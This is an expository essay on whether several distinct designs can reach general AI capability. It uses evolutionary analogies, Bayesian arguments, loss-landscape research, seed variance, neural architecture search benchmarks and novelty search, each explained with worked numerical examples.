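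The results depend on how long the runs last and where they start. In one experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 31,000 generations. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at generation 30,000 could have wrongly concluded that the bacteria were unable to evolve this ability. In replays by Blount and colleagues, the ability evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so the success rate depended on the starting point.

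Twelve runs are also few. If each had a 22% chance of success, all twelve would still fail about one time in twenty:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Repeated success from similar starting points is weak evidence that different designs can reach general capability. Powell and Mariscal describe systems in which close relatives keep arriving at the same result while distant lineages do not. Similarly, a thousand successful runs of one architecture could show that its training is reliable without showing that any other architecture works. The starting points need to be far apart, but we can observe only one history of AI research as a whole. The nearest substitute for a second history is to compare designs from different people, provided they really worked independently.

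### Independent successes

Powell and Mariscal argue that a few highly independent repetitions are better evidence than many that share a cause. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but every case required beetles, which might never have existed. Image-forming eyes are stronger evidence, because they evolved in very different animals and the laws of optics hold everywhere.

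Designs that share a part can still have arisen independently. Vertebrates and insects both rely on a gene called Pax-6 to start building an eye, but the gene does not determine the eye's particular structure, so Powell and Mariscal count complex eyes as largely independent. Whether shared parts undermine independence matters for AI because laboratories read the same papers and train on much of the same text. Biologists can test what a shared gene does by disabling it, and AI researchers can similarly remove a component and retrain the network, which they call an ablation.

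A calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose the two pictures start with even odds. If there are many routes, a second design passes with probability 0.8. If there is one, it passes with probability 0.2, which isn't zero because the design may be a disguised variant of the first. By Bayes' rule, each independent success multiplies the odds in favour of many routes by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After three, the probability of many routes is

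0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98%

If the three are copies of one success, the second and third would have passed under either picture and add nothing:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

A hundred copies would leave it at 80%.

The same calculation can account for the other pitfalls. Suppose the test is so easy that a second design passes with probability 0.7 even if there is only one real route. Three independent successes then raise the probability of many routes to only 60%. Or suppose the original figures hold, but people published the three successes and left out seven independent failures. Three factors of 4 in favour and seven against give odds of 1 to 256, so the probability of many routes is about 0.4% rather than 98%.

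Abandoned designs can also bias the record the other way. If a team dropped a design for lack of money or suitable hardware before testing it fairly, counting it as a failure rather than as missing data would make a single route look more likely than it is.

### Records of failure and proofs of a ceiling

Under the same assumptions, each independent failure divides the odds of many routes by 4. Ten in a row would reduce them to about one in a million, but no number of failures reduces them to zero, because there is always an untried design, a larger scale or a longer run. The failures also may not be independent. If one team tunes ten designs badly in the same way, the result is closer to one failure than to ten. The single-route picture is much easier to refute, since one clear success by a design that shares nothing essential with the first is enough.

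A single success doesn't prove that there was only one way to succeed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why something might appear only once in evolution without being improbable. Other cases may have died out and left no trace. The first success may have taken the resources that later ones needed, or changed the environment so that nothing could start the same way again.

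Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, apply this reasoning to the capture of energy from light, which has evolved in only two known forms. In their model, one form does better in dim light and the other in bright light, so a third form can't get established because it would start out less efficient than both. A new AI design also has to compete with mature ones from the beginning, so its failure may be due more to its late arrival than to a limit on how good it could become.

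A proof of a ceiling avoids these problems, because it covers every member of a class, including those that nobody has tried. Take a program that reads two switches. It starts from a number s, adds a if the first switch is on and b if the second is on, and answers yes if the total exceeds t. Its task is to answer yes when exactly one switch is on. To get both of those cases right it needs

s + a > t and s + b > t, so 2s + a + b > 2t

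To answer no when both switches are off or both are on, it needs

s ≤ t and s + a + b ≤ t, so 2s + a + b ≤ 2t

The two conclusions contradict each other, so the program gets at most three of the four cases right, whatever numbers it uses and however long anyone trains it. Failed training runs alone could not prove this limit, however many there were.

The proof applies only to the class it describes. If the program may also add a fourth number, c, when both switches are on, it can get all four cases right, for example with s = 0, a = b = 1, c = −2 and t = 0.5. Likewise, a proven limit for one kind of network might not hold once developers add memory, tools or a different kind of layer. The limit would count against that kind of network as a route to general capability only if it were below the required level. To show that only one route exists, someone would need such a proof for every other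 class of design.

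## The weights of a single network

Training that takes small steps towards lower loss could end at a bad local minimum, one far above the lowest loss the network could reach. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, a 1996 paper by Peter Auer and two colleagues, gave researchers reason to worry about this, since a network has many neurons. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe a very different view, in which bad local minima are probably rare in large networks and the main obstacle is saddle points, from which training can still reduce the loss. They also note a large gap between what theorists can prove and what works in practice.

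### Why most stationary points are saddles

A stationary point is one where the loss has no slope in any direction. Whether it is a minimum depends on how the loss curves around it. With n weights there are n perpendicular directions to check, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all of them. If a coin toss decided whether each direction curved up or down, the chance of a minimum would be

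2⁻ⁿ

That probability is one in four for two weights, about one in a thousand for ten, and about 10⁻³⁰¹ for a thousand. Even small language models have millions of weights.

Minima can be a tiny share of stationary points and still be numerous, as the switches showed. If each added weight tripled the number of stationary points and halved the share that are minima, the number of minima would still grow by half each time. The curvatures also aren't independent, because they shift together as the loss changes. At the global minimum no direction curves down, which would be practically impossible in a large network if each curvature were an independent coin toss. So the calculation is only a heuristic, and what matters is how high the loss is at the minima.

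In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (2007), the physicists Bray and Dean calculated the average number of stationary points in a smooth random landscape at each height and with each share of downward directions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied the result to machine learning in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In high dimensions, nearly all stationary points lie close to a single curve along which the share of downward directions rises with the loss. Stationary points far above the global minimum are therefore almost certain to be saddles, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

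Stationary points with lower loss are more likely to be minima, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are a thousand directions, and each independently curves up with a probability that rises as the loss falls. A minimum must curve up in all of them. At a probability of 0.5, almost no stationary points are minima. At 0.99, about one in 23,000 is, and at 0.999, more than a third are.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network trained on shrunken images. They used a method that converges to stationary points of every kind, and the points it found lay along a rising curve, as predicted. Many directions at these points were almost flat. Training can cross such a plateau, but so slowly that it seems to have reached a minimum.

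A network's loss is not the kind of random landscape this theory describes. Even for such landscapes, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) proved in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* that the layering of stationary points by height appears in only one of three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the number of dimensions.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive a random landscape from the network itself. Their network used ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path on which every neuron is active contributes its input times the product of the weights along it. They then replaced the inputs with independent random numbers, chose at random whether each path was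 active, and fixed the sum of the squared weights. With these changes, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a relative of the disordered magnet with twenty switches. In a large spin glass of this type, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum.

In a real network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active, not a coin toss. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the model's assumptions "very strong". They extended the calculation to other kinds of neurons and found both strengths and weaknesses in the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently given up on deriving an explicit link and instead study spin glasses as a simplified setting for training. The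 model is a reason to expect good minima, but it can't guarantee them for any actual network.

### Paths between trained networks

In 2018 two groups looked for barriers directly by training networks from different random starting points and searching for paths of low loss between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined two networks with a bent line and trained the position of the bend to lower the average loss along it. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method that chemists use to find the easiest way for a molecule to change shape. Both groups found paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant, a result known as mode connectivity. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes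 and Fast Ensembling*, later extended the paths to multidimensional regions that join many trained networks at once.

A toy network shows how such a path can exist. Its task is to output the absolute value of a number, so 1 for both 1 and −1. Two ReLU neurons are enough. In network A, the first neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and responds to positive inputs, the second has an incoming weight of −1 and responds to negative ones, and the output is the sum of the two responses. Network B is the same except that the two weights are swapped. Both networks have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for everything, so the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1 is 1. A bent path with a lower error first reduces the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0. It then moves that weight to −1 while raising the second neuron's weight from −1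 to 0 at the same rate, and finally raises the second weight to 1. The error on this path never exceeds 1/2. No path can stay below 1/2, because at some point no neuron responds to one of the two inputs.

If each network has a third neuron with an outgoing weight of 0, this spare neuron can gradually replace the first neuron as the first neuron's outgoing weight falls to 0. The first neuron's incoming weight can then change from 1 to −1 without affecting the output, which lets the first neuron replace the second. The second neuron's incoming weight can then change to 1, which lets it replace the spare. The error stays at zero throughout, and the spare neuron ends up unused.

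Real networks usually have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, which may be why such paths are common. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a proof by Nguyen that, under certain conditions, the region below any given level of loss is connected. In networks that meet those conditions, no barrier separates a minimum from better ones. Experiments on trained networks support a weaker conclusion, because they connect only points that training has already reached, and worse minima could still exist elsewhere.

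### Reordering the neurons

A and B also illustrate a symmetry. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. Three hidden neurons can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which gives six equivalent copies of the network. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways. If one copy is a local minimum, so are all the others, so a landscape can have an enormous number of minima but very few distinct solutions.

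In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this symmetry explains most of the apparent separation between trained networks. If the networks are wide enough, they proposed, one can reorder the neurons of one so that even the straight line to the other has low loss. The usual measure is the loss barrier:

barrier(A, B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B) ]

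Here L is the loss, and λA + (1 − λ)B is the weighted average of the two lists of weights. The formula measures how far the loss rises above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. It applies only to the straight line between them, so a curved path may keep the loss lower, as one did in the toy network.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture with a procedure called weight matching:

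1. Start with network B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer. For each pair of one neuron from A and one from B, multiply the corresponding incoming weights and add up the products. Do the same for the outgoing weights, and add the two sums to get the pair's score.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's neurons to match.
4. Go on to another layer, using the new order, and continue until no layer changes.

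In the two-neuron network, keeping B's order gives a total of 0 and swapping its neurons gives 4. After the swap, the two networks are identical and the barrier falls from 1 to 0. Weight matching uses neither data nor the loss. Each reordering makes the weights more similar or leaves their similarity unchanged, so the method is itself a hill climb and can stop at an order that is only locally best. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes activation matching, which instead pairs neurons that respond alike to the same data.

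The procedure worked for wide networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20, a standard image network, had to be 32 times its usual width before reordering removed most of the barrier. Even where pairs of networks do connect, the networks need not all share one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the conjecture, in which each pair may have its own reordering, from a strong version, in which one reordering per network must work for all pairs, as a single basin would require.

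Researchers took longer to do this with Transformers because Transformers have more symmetries. A Transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers. After slightly rewriting the network, one can rotate that list as if it were a point in space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the output. Attention also runs in parallel units called heads, and one can split a head into two that each supply part of its output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combined four classes of such changes. They started with weight matching and then refined the changes through training. At each step they averaged the two networks in roughly equal proportions, measured the averaged network's loss, and adjusted the alignment to reduce that loss.

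They applied this to small image Transformers trained from four random starts and to two small language models in the style of GPT-2. These are the barriers on test data:

| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, with reordering in place of rotation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
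| Trained, with all symmetries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappears for the image networks and is much lower, but still noticeable, for text. A rise of 0.41 in the loss multiplies perplexity, a common measure for text equal to e raised to the power of the loss, by about 1.5. Because the alignment was trained to make the averaged network work, the result shows only that a good alignment exists, not how training reached the two solutions.

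### What a low barrier means

Two networks joined by a straight line of low loss may not have learned the same thing, as work on width shows. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without reordering any neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points at the midpoint, compared with 5.1 points after weight matching. The loss barrier was also close to zero once they rescaled the network's outputs, which corrects its confidence without changing its answers.

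Their explanation is that the two sets of weights hardly interfere with each other in a wide network. Each layer of the averaged network produces roughly the sum of the two originals' outputs, at reduced strength, and the final answer is close to a vote between them. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, then searched for reorderings that reduce interference instead of making the weights similar. This worked at smaller widths. They also combined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing by adding their weights. Those two networks had learned different things, so a barrier near zero is weak evidence that two networks are versions of the same solution.

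Removing the symmetry doesn't necessarily leave a single solution either. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which some of each neuron's weights are fixed at values specific to that neuron, so that neurons can't simply be swapped. But real inputs contain a lot of redundant information, so a neuron that can't use one pixel may recover its brightness from neighbouring pixels and still be able to perform another neuron's function. When this happens, large families of nearly equivalent solutions remain. Whether separate training runs give a neuron the same function depends on how much larger its weights would have to be to perform a different one.

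Trained networks may not be at a local maximum of accuracy. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths, aligned them in 50 pairs, and measured accuracy on new images along the line between each pair. At 16 times the usual width, accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points about a tenth of the way from either end, then fell towards the middle. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, and moving towards an unaligned network reduced accuracy slightly. This small gain shows that a better network can lie close by in a direction that random trials would miss. It doesn't show that training stopped too early, because training minimises loss on the training examples, and the gain was in accuracy on new images.

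### When training does get stuck

Small networks can get stuck in bad local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained one network to match the outputs of another of the same size, so a perfect solution existed. A computer-assisted proof showed that this task can have inferior local minima with 6 to 20 neurons. In experiments, training often ended in one, and did so more often as both networks grew. Giving the trained network a few more neurons than the original made such minima much rarer. Spare capacity therefore helps, as the third neuron did in the toy network, but size alone doesn't if the task grows with the network.

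Training can also get stuck when neurons stop responding. If a ReLU neuron's weighted input is negative for every example, the neuron always outputs zero, and a tiny change to its incoming weights has no effect. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) uses this to construct bad minima for a simple classification problem. It also gives an example in which a small network very probably gets stuck and a large one very probably reaches the global minimum.

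Noise can free a network that is stuck. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concerns grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. The paper identifies a local minimum in a small network and a barrier between it and the global minimum. Training escapes through the randomness of its steps, and the average waiting time follows a law from chemistry:

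waiting time ∝ e^(barrier ÷ noise)

The noise grows with the step size and shrinks with the number of examples used per step. When the researchers varied the step size, the logarithm of the waiting time followed the predicted straight line almost exactly. Under this law, halving the noise raises an exponential factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A local minimum that briefly delays one run can therefore be practically permanent in another.

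Ordinary training recipes sometimes fail too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs of a language model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three did worse, ending at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These figures can't show whether the three failed runs were in local minima, on plateaus or damaged by instability. A team that had trained only one of these three might have blamed the model's design.

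Many settings of a network's weights reach the lowest possible training loss, but some of them do badly on new examples. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that standard training can end at one of these bad settings if it starts from specially prepared weights. The researchers prepared these weights using the training inputs but not the correct answers. Training from ordinary random weights consistently avoided the bad settings, so part of neural networks' success comes from where training usually starts.

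### Equal loss and unequal skills

Language models trained from different seeds usually reach similar losses, but they don't become the same model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size and both after sudden jumps in the loss. Individual answers varied much more. The agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of the questions, that means they agree on

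0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in eight models with 1.3 billion weights, whose scores on many tests varied greatly while their perplexity stayed fairly stable.

Some skills are nearly all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds per network size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly couldn't. They also made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, replaced each copy's final layers with random ones, and continued training on a mixture that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored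 near zero, but their training losses showed no such split. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

Their grammar experiment shows most clearly that the loss doesn't determine which rule a network learns. The networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". A network could fit such examples by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary to the front. These rules give different results for "The dog that can bark has slept", where the main auxiliary is "has" but the first is "can". Most six-layer networks correctly moved the main auxiliary on nearly every test sentence, but some moved the first one just as consistently. Changing the rest of the training text altered how many networks learned each rule, but even the most favourable mixture didn't make every network learn the correct one.

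A missing skill can also have little effect on loss, because loss is an average over all predictions. If a skill matters for one prediction in 10,000, and lacking it adds 3 to the loss on that prediction, the average rises by 0.0003. The five successful runs in *Through the Looking Glass* differed in loss by up to 0.036, about 120 times as much.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated why skills appear in some training runs and not in others. They gave the PolyPythias models a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. The models that learned it did so suddenly, when several attention heads learned which earlier positions to draw on. Copying those attention patterns into a version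 of the model saved just before the change recovered most of the skill. Larger models may find the right patterns sooner because they have more heads to search with.

A second experiment suggests that many of these failures are plateaus, the flat stretches that Dauphin and colleagues had warned can look like minima. Baherwani and colleagues trained Transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, each of which depends on three cells in the row before. Learning took longer to begin when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the relevant cells, learning began almost immediately. All these models had fewer than a billion weights and were trained on elementary skills, so larger models may behave differently with harder ones.

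Chance still matters at larger sizes, at least when developers adapt a finished model to a new task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Changing the random seed affected accuracy more than any change they made to the data or the recipe. They would have needed about 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest improvement, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 runs of each to confirm an improvement of 3.2 points.

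## A catalogue of image classifiers and a robot in a maze

Scoring an architecture means training a whole network, so researchers usually test only a few of the possible designs. But Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, trained all of the roughly 423,000 designs in one family of small image classifiers and published the results as a table. A program that searches for good architectures can look up a design's score there in milliseconds, and anyone can count the local maxima in this landscape of designs.

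Every design contains nine copies of a small unit, called a cell, and only the cell varies between designs. A cell has up to five operations and up to nine connections. Each operation is one of three types. A 3×3 convolution computes a weighted sum over a pixel and the eight around it, a 1×1 convolution processes one pixel position at a time, and max-pooling keeps the largest value in each 3×3 patch. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in one operation or one connection.

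Most of the designs label more than 90% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best reaches 94.32%, while cells modelled on two well-known human designs, ResNet and Inception, reach 93.12% and 92.95%. Eleven other designs score too close to the best for the measurements to reliably separate them from it. The share of designs that are good enough therefore falls from most of them to very few as the required accuracy rises from 90% to 94.3%.

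### Hill climbing in the catalogue

*On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) counted 5,908 local maxima among the 359,000 designs whose cells have all five operations. A search that always moves to the best neighbouring design reaches a local maximum and stops after about three steps on average. But half of all starting points lead to maxima that beat more than 98% of the designs, because the better maxima tend to be reachable from more starting points. Stopping at a local maximum therefore matters little here unless the search must find the very best design.

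A smaller table, *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), covers 15,625 designs. Each has six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, so a design has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbours. With random scores, one design in 25 should be a local maximum, or 625 in all. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, started a hill climb from every design, using three sets of scores:

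| Source of the scores | Local maxima | Starts that reach the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.71% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.717% |

The random scores gave almost exactly the expected number of maxima, and the averaged real scores gave about 30 times fewer.

The gap between the top two rows comes from noise, because results vary between training runs. Suppose one design is truly 0.1 percentage points better than its neighbour, and chance shifts each score by about 0.2 points. One run of each would then rank them wrongly about 36% of the time. If a mediocre design gets a lucky run, a team that tests each change only once may mistake it for a local maximum and stop there, even though a neighbouring design is better.

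With the noise reduced, hill climbing with restarts beat more elaborate search methods both on NAS-Bench-101 and in a larger space of about 10¹⁸ designs. The larger space has too many networks to train, so a statistical model estimated their scores, and the estimated landscape may be smoother than the real one.

Even random search can do well. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a version that starts training many random designs and soon drops the weak ones. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method at the time. Another method, DARTS, still did better. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains why random search is hard to beat in some spaces. Testing k random designs will, on average, turn up one in the top 100/k per cent, so 2,000 tests should find one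 in the top 0.05%, which is enough if the space is full of good designs.

In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search over 2,000 of the NAS-Bench-101 designs averaged 93.66% accuracy, about half a point less than a search with perfect information would get. The survey also reports that random search does poorly in large, varied spaces, while local search does well in both small and large spaces.

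People had already done much of the searching when they chose these spaces. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) sampled more than 200 designs from the space that DARTS searches and found that their accuracies were all within one percentage point of each other. The training method affected accuracy much more than the choice of design. Ying and colleagues also kept their space small enough to train every design in it, which meant leaving out more complex designs already known to do better.

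All 423,000 designs use the same skeleton and training recipe, and nearly all rely on convolutions, so they could count as one design under a loose enough definition. The table shows that this kind of design can vary a great deal and still perform well. Comparisons between whole families of networks are needed to tell whether very different kinds can match it.

### A robot that follows its score

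Hill climbing can fail badly on a problem that looks much easier. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) simulated a robot that had to reach the exit of a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four more indicated the rough direction of the exit. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed.

The search looks for a good network, not for a path. It uses an evolutionary method called NEAT, which keeps a population of networks, breeds from the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and gradually adds neurons and connections. The obvious score is closeness to the exit:

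score = constant − distance from the exit when time runs out

In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends come close to the exit, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot partway along the correct route therefore scores lower than one stuck in a dead end, and selection tends to eliminate it. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate designs that do lead to the goal. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

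Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the exit when it chooses which robots to breed from:

1. Run every robot and record where it finishes.
2. Find the k robots, in the current population or an archive of past ones, that finished nearest to that place. The average distance to them is the robot's novelty.
3. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed from the most novel robots, with random changes.
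5. Stop if a robot has finished within five units of the exit, and otherwise repeat.

Suppose k is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, giving it a novelty of 2. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, has a novelty of 25, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. The experiment used squared distances, which favour isolated robots even more. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there scores almost no novelty.

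Lehman and Stanley compared both methods with a control that picked parents at random:

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, guiding the search by closeness to the exit helped, though novelty search needed only about a third as many trials. In the hard maze, using closeness worked no better than searching without a guide.

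Novelty search still depended on how people chose to describe a robot's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described it by where the robot finished, and the goal was to finish in a particular place. When they used only the closeness score, so that robots in very different places could count as the same, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A coarse description that kept distant places apart worked much better. With the maze divided into a four-by-four grid, the search took about three times as many trials but still found the exit.

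Removing two outer walls from the maze made novelty search fail almost every time. A robot could then always finish somewhere new by wandering in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. Anyone using novelty search to look for general capability would face a similar problem, since a program can behave differently in endless ways without becoming more capable. The researchers also built the maze to be deceptive, so their result shows how badly a search can go wrong by following a sensible score, but not how often this happens in AI research.

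### One picture and two networks

On the website Picbreeder, people rather than a score decided which pictures to breed. Each picture came from a small neural network that receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT bred the next set. There was no overall target, so if an egg began to look like a teapot, the user could start breeding teapots. Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull.

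Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the skull network with one that learned the same picture by gradient descent, the usual method of training. They first rewrote the evolved network as a standard layered one without changing what it computes. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it until it reproduced the picture almost perfectly. Gradient descent failed on the original evolved wiring, even though that wiring can draw the skull with the right weights. The layered version allows many more connections, and these extra dimensions may have let training succeed.

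The two networks draw the same skull differently. The researchers could see what each neuron did by drawing its response to every pixel as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the last is symmetrical. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained one only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should vary separately affect one another.

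So two networks can have the same score but very different neighbours. Many of the evolved network's neighbours draw other sensible skulls, which makes it a better starting point for drawing a new face. If the same is true of large systems, two designs that both reach a required level could differ greatly in how easily developers can improve them.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They accept that such failures become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracturing could remain. If so, testing a model's answers can't show whether it is fractured, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings.

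The skull is weak evidence about models of that size. Unlike ordinary training, Picbreeder has human judges, wiring that grows and no fixed target, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered. Users also kept choosing networks whose offspring looked interesting, whereas the networks trained by gradient descent were rewarded only for copying one picture exactly. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is generally better, and they think other ways of using gradient descent might produce less fracturing.

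### Ways to leave a local maximum

The simplest remedy is to start again somewhere else. In NAS-Bench-201 with averaged scores, a random start reaches the best design 47.4% of the time, so the chance that at least one of five starts does is

1 − 0.526⁵ ≈ 96%

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked in only 3 of 40 runs. At that rate, a searcher would need about 39 runs for a 95% chance of success, and each run could take up to 250,000 trials. When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 trials on average. Restarts work well only when good maxima have reasonably large basins.

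Another option is to accept some losses. A method called simulated annealing always accepts improvements, and accepts a worse design with probability

e^(−loss ÷ temperature)

The temperature starts high and gradually falls. In the three-switch device, leaving 000 means accepting a loss of 1. The search accepts that proposed step 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, and less than 1% of the time at 0.2. Wide barriers are harder to cross because the search has to accept several losses in a row, while every step back counts as an improvement. Tabu search deals with this by temporarily forbidding a return to recent designs. Noise in the scores can also push a search across a barrier, as it does in network training, but in NAS-Bench-201 it also created false maxima. Evolving populations can cross barriers in other ways.

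A search can also keep many designs instead of only the best one. Fitness sharing lowers the score of designs that resemble many others, and MAP-Elites keeps the best design found for each type of behaviour. A design that scores poorly overall can then survive long enough to lead to a better one. These methods need more trials, and someone has to decide what counts as a different type.

Adding dimensions can open a new route, as the fourth switch did, and NEAT adds dimensions whenever it adds a neuron. Researchers sometimes change the task instead, training on a series of easier goals first. Lehman and Stanley object that designing such a series requires knowing the stepping stones in advance. They also point out that a method guided only by the score, however cleverly it explores, may fail if the score provides too little information about how to reach the goal.

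### Searches run by AI

Language models can now propose the designs in such a search. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve use them to look for new programs and algorithms. Other systems look for architectures, including the one in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), which keeps a branching tree of designs and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.91% to 94.11%. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports 105 new designs for linear attention, a relative of Transformer attention that needs less computation. The best beat DeltaNet, an existing design, by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human improvements. This is real progress, but the new designs belong to a family that people had already invented.

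Separate runs can also end at different designs that work about equally well. In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026), AI agents stacked standard blocks to build networks for scientific problems such as fluid flow. On one test problem, three runs produced three different stacks, with errors of 0.0429, 0.0419 and 0.0404. These look like distinct designs with similar accuracy, although all three were built from the same set of blocks. Agents that followed fixed rules instead of using a language model did at least as well on that problem, with errors between 0.0396 and 0.0410.

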